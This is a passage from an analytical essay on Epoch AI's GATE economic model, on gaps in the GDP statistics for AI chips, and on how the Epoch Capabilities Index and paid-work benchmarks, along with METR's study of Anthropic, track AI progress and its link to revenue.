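| Economic growth | Above 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated | 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated (all three) |

For the right-hand column, they had the planner underestimate the payoff from research by a factor of ten and believe there was an even chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. They were surprised that growth still rose so much. At the default settings, AI must automate about 50–70% of tasks to produce what they call explosive growth, meaning growth above 30% a year. With all three modules on, explosive growth still occurs around full automation.

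GATE's default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which its developers consider extremely unlikely. Official statistics miss some of AI's contribution, but far too little to hide growth that fast. In Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz and three colleagues estimated that the statistics had understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year. The latest quarterly figure for American growth was an annual rate of 1.5%.

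The error comes from how GDP accounts treat companies that design chips in the United States but have them made abroad and sell them there. Suppose Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000, and an American data center then buys it for $50,000 as part of a server. The accounts add $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, for a net effect of zero. Nvidia's $30,000 contribution should count as an export, but it goes unrecorded because the chip was never shipped out of the United States. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed this explanation. If Nvidia's profits keep growing at their recent rate, the error could reach almost two percentage points by the end of 2028, which would be a serious problem for anyone using GDP to look for early effects of AI.

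GATE's investment figure, $25 trillion for 2025, is even further from reality. Josh You put actual capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output and about one twenty-fifth of GATE's figure for the year before.

The model's figure is so large because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI could take over much of that work. Even a huge investment would pay off if it brought full automation forward. Potlogea and Ho considered several reasons why nobody invests that much. Companies may capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, but the spillover module, which accounts for this, barely changes the 2025 figure on its own. Uncertainty reduces the figure considerably, but still leaves it far above actual investment. Investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will be cheap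 enough for physical work, or simply do what others are doing. They may also see flaws in the model that its makers have missed.

They could not identify the main cause, but took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside AI's possible harms. That inference seems weak, because when a model is off by a factor of more than 25, the model is at least as likely to be wrong as nearly every investor in the world. The planner also maximizes the benefit to everyone, while companies invest for their own profit, so the figure would not predict their spending even if the rest of the model were right.

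### Criticisms and replies

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and thought highly of it. As far as he knew, nobody had previously distinguished hardware improvements, which help only new chips, from software improvements, which help all chips. His main criticism was that the model keeps ρ fixed. AI systems that start out doing routine work for experts might later manage or replace those experts, and he thought many of the model's conclusions might not hold if ρ changed over time. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that a single fixed value for ρ is too simple.

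He also objected to treating "digital workers" as something a society can accumulate, since it really accumulates algorithms and chips. This is partly a matter of wording, and the paper calls the term a metaphor. More practically, research can have harmful side effects, such as weapons that people lose control of. The spillover module counts only the benefits that companies ignore, so it can make AI investment look too low but never too high.

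A more basic problem is that AI in GATE can replace people at every task, given enough compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that physical work will probably also require robots, and that leaving them out leads to some unrealistic predictions, including the enormous early investment. The model also leaves out new kinds of work that people might move into. Potlogea and Ho reply that other critics find GATE too cautious, because AI in the model does not speed up research outside AI itself. This is fair, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel out. They also make a stronger claim, that GATE makes it hard to understand why some economists are confident that explosive growth won't happen. But economists who doubt that compute will ever automate every task have little reason to be persuaded by simulations built on that assumption.

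GATE has no firms or markets, so it cannot represent competition between laboratories. It also produces no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. Golub considered a planner a reasonable place to start. In theory, competitive markets with no spillovers and no missing markets would reach the same outcome as a planner, but the AI industry does not meet those conditions.

Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE's predictions are "not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts". They show what would follow from a given set of assumptions, and Epoch AI considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. The software can also fail to find the planner's best choice, so Epoch AI advises changing the settings slightly to check whether a surprising result persists.

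GATE cannot show whether economic indicators are better than benchmarks, because it assumes the link between compute and automation rather than measuring it. Nobody has observed T, the compute needed to automate everything. The researchers chose the starting share of automated tasks to make the model's spending on compute match actual spending, not by counting real tasks. GATE also depends on benchmarks, since estimates of how quickly software improves come largely from studies of how quickly the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls.

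### If AI research comes first

In a 2025 *Gradient Updates* essay, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work throughout the economy rather than from research and development (R&D). They said R&D accounts for less of economic growth than people tend to assume. They also said research jobs involve so many different skills that AI that could fully automate research could probably do most other jobs too. If so, AI should have large effects on sales and output before it can fully automate research, and those figures would give some warning that this was approaching.

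GATE cannot be used to test this claim because it assumes much the same thing. In the model, AI raises output only by doing more labor tasks and has no effect on research in other fields. Erdil started the project, and Barnett also worked on it.

Economic indicators would be much less useful if AI automated its own development before other work. A laboratory could move chips from serving customers to research. Its models might then improve faster while its revenue fell and its total compute spending stayed the same. There are signs that AI is doing a growing share of AI development work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. Heavy use is not the same as automation, and rapid growth from a low base is common, but sales figures don't include any of this internal use.

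The warning would come later if automated research led to better models more quickly. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argued that the difficulty of dividing up, coordinating and combining work might hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Slower progress would leave more time for the effects to appear in revenue and output.

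## Why Epoch still runs benchmarks

A developer can run benchmarks on a model before it has any customers, so benchmarks may detect faster progress inside laboratories that sales figures would miss. Epoch has kept investing in benchmarks despite its writers' doubts about what the scores mean for the economy. Epoch AI (2026) named benchmarks and evaluations as one of its three main areas of work for 2026.

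### What the Benchmarking Hub collects

The Benchmarking Hub combines Epoch's own test results with scores from other organizations' leaderboards and from developers. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests from the Hub that feed into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch now reports for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the tests itself, including GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and several versions of FrontierMath, its own mathematics benchmark. Scores for another 32 come from outside leaderboards, and scores for the other 14 come from developers' reports. Developers can choose to publish only flattering scores, so the index would be less trustworthy without Epoch's own tests and the outside leaderboards.

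Some of the companies whose models Epoch tests also pay for its work. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and xAI and Google DeepMind paid for evaluations of their models' mathematical abilities. METR funded a benchmark of long software projects. Epoch publishes its clients and conflicts of interest, which lets readers take the conflicts into account but doesn't remove them. It also keeps 20 of the Tier 4 problems as a private holdout set.

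The first version of FrontierMath also turned out to have errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 problems and 40% of its Tier 4 problems. Epoch corrects for this by treating the highest achievable score as 100%, so a raw score of 40% in Tiers 1–3, where the ceiling was 57%, counts as 70%. By January 2026, models had between them solved 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 35%. If 40% of those problems were faulty, only about 29 were solvable and the models had solved nearly 60% of them, so the test was probably much closer to saturation than it looked.

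### How the index deals with saturation

Anson Ho, whose attempts to automate his own job left him skeptical of benchmarks, also helped develop the method behind the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests of varying difficulty into one scale. Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of its employees were co-authors.

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score is

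1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. Suppose a test has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. If a model's capability rises from −1 to 1, its score rises from 27% to 73%. An equal rise in capability from 3 to 5 improves the score only from 95% to 99%, which is easy to mistake for a slowdown. But on a harder test, with the same slope and a difficulty of 4, the same rise takes the score from 27% to 73%.

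A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, even if not every model has taken every test. Results from models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one show how much harder the second is. The slopes vary a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two tests of equal difficulty. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better but saturates sooner.

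The index still needs a supply of hard tests, since no formula can rank two models that both get perfect scores on every test. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Very new tests can be too hard. When almost every model fails one, the fit has little information to use, and Ho and colleagues think it tends to overestimate the test's difficulty.

A single number for capability is a simplification, but it predicts scores fairly well. Across benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Its predictions were less accurate where laboratories had different strengths. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming test and lower on one that involved images.

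*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new way to calculate the uncertainty in these scores and the probability that one model is better than another. The November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, an uncertainty that a ranking by score alone would not show.

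### What the index shows about the pace of progress

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The earlier trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval reaching about 174, so the result was surprisingly high but not far outside the expected range. Bogaart and colleagues rightly treat it as one data point.

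In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models. The measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to judge, including a lot of office work.

One objection to all such trends is that ECI points have no natural meaning. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, but it could have chosen any other two numbers. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* accepts that a score means nothing by itself but argues that changes in the rate of progress are meaningful. With different reference numbers, the reasoning models' rate would still be 2.3 times the earlier one.

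This answers only part of the objection. A different scale could rank every model in the same order but stretch the distances between the best ones, making progress appear to speed up. In the ECI, the logistic formula determines those distances. A ten-point gain anywhere on the scale multiplies a model's odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI and by about two on WeirdML. That is a reasonable way to define equal steps, but each step may not add the same amount to a model's usefulness.

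Index scores can be related to time, which is a more natural unit. Ho and colleagues found that their scores explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, while the median individual benchmark explained 62%. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This relationship is hard to check for the newest models because METR's measure has also saturated.

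### Burnham's defense of benchmarks

Greg Burnham defends benchmarks by claiming less for them than their names suggest. In Epoch AI's May podcast episode, he extended his point about GPQA to benchmarks in general. Unless the developer cheated by training the model on the answers, a good score is strong evidence that the model can do similar tasks, but not of much else. Benchmark designers should therefore choose tasks that matter, so that the result is useful even if it doesn't generalize to other tasks.

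One of his examples is MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR. A model has to write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. It can read the documentation and run the original without limit, but it can't see the original's code. At the time of the podcast, models could rebuild a text-formatting program of about 16,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main engineer, guessed that this would take an experienced programmer several weeks without AI. The models had made progress on some programs of around 100,000 lines but had not finished them.

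Adamczewski meant MirrorCode to be very hard, yet models mastered many of the early tasks before its release. Burnham sees this as a success for benchmarking, because people had only a vague impression that AI had become good at programming, and the test showed that it could complete large projects when told exactly what the program should do. He would even value a benchmark that models saturated on the day it came out. This is fair, but a benchmark can show this only once, and tracking further progress then requires a new one.

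His other example, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of unsolved problems that mathematicians want solved, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Solving one is real mathematics, so there is no question of whether the test resembles it. But only some problems have solutions that a program can check, and a solution that mathematicians want may have no commercial value.

Adamczewski, who was more troubled by the gap between scores and real-world effects, asked how similar a task must be to those on the benchmark for Burnham's rule to apply. Neither had a precise answer. The defense is convincing in its narrow form, but employers usually want to know about tasks that differ somewhat from the ones tested.

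Burnham's essay on nine questions that benchmarks can help answer, which Epoch AI published in August 2026, partly addresses this concern. One question is whether AI can move from narrow tasks to whole jobs. Epoch's polls show that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. If that changed, Burnham would expect more disruption in the labor market and continued fast growth in AI companies' revenue. His favorite test of messy work is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. He expects more tests of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies rather than conventional benchmarks.

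He also wants tests of abilities that could bring in many new customers, as coherent conversation did for ChatGPT. He guesses that the next such ability will be fast, reliable use of ordinary computer programs. Another candidate is guiding a less skilled technician through the repair of a factory machine. Such tests could help forecasters judge when the next burst of revenue growth will start. But Burnham says he doesn't know how fast or reliable a model must be before people adopt it, so even a good test would give only a rough warning.

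A third question is why scores on such different benchmarks rise together. Developers may buy training data for every field they expect people to test, or models may have a general ability that improves all their work, somewhat like IQ in people. The answer affects how much we can infer from the ECI about jobs that no benchmark covers. A general ability should carry over to those jobs, but separate training for each field might not.

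### Three tests of paid work

Several other organizations have built benchmarks from work that people do for pay. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Grading | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly multimedia | 29 hours | Experts compare the result with the freelancer's | 4% |
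| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | An AI model checks the result against a list of required facts | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 74%, including ties |

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from the most realistic source. Its projects come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and clients paid about $600 per project on average. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Professionals invented the tasks for the other two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and GDPval. APEX-Agents adds some realism by giving the model a messy collection of files, many of them irrelevant, while GDPval supplies only what the task requires.

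All three leave out the back-and-forth of normal work. The model receives one set of instructions and submits one result, without asking the client what they meant or learning that the client has changed their mind. It also doesn't have to know a company's policies or strategy. Brand and Burnham therefore expected models with high scores to shift professionals' time toward planning and checking rather than replace them.

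Scores on the hardest of the three have since risen quickly. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index*, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Early tests gave agents only an hour and little useful software, which may have lowered their scores. But the testers had fixed much of this before they evaluated Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 4%. Most of the later improvement therefore probably had other causes, including better models.

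Fable 5.2 nevertheless failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees when Hong tested it on Epoch's own work in the same month. The two results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a complete brief and existing work to match, whereas much of the difficulty at Epoch is judging what is good enough to publish. The comparison supports Brand and Burnham's caution about automation, even though models have improved much faster on the Remote Labor Index than its early scores suggested.

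### Testing before any sale

Tests can reveal progress that sales cannot, as METR's study of Anthropic shows. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

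Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate relied on a version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses Epoch's method but adds the company's internal benchmarks, as a statistical consultant explained in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

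The acceleration does not seem to be peculiar to Anthropic's internal tests, based on a rough check against Epoch's public scores. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Scores rose about 13 points a year in the first period and 24 in the second, or 1.9 times as fast. Three models are too few for a reliable estimate, and the last score is unusually high.

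The cause of the current acceleration is harder to determine. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

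Such measurements can inform safety decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

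### Converting capability into revenue

In his August essay, Burnham hoped that researchers might one day convert a point on the ECI into an amount of revenue, which would give an acceleration in the index an obvious economic meaning. The AI Futures Project has come closest, with its rule that the leading developer's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points. If the best score kept rising by 14 points a year, the rule would imply that revenue grows almost ninefold a year, but its forecasters assume only five- to sevenfold growth.

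The best ECI score has risen less steadily relative to the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 the score rose by 12.4 points while revenue grew 4.6-fold, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in revenue. From January to August 2026 it rose by 7.4 points while revenue grew 3.5-fold, or about 14 points per tenfold increase. The scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the two rates may not differ, but they are too imprecise to establish a conversion between revenue and ECI points.

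The two measures can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, while its models, according to METR, were improving about twice as fast as before. Test scores are better evidence of whether Anthropic's research is speeding up, but lenders who want to know whether it can pay for its chips would learn more from its sales.
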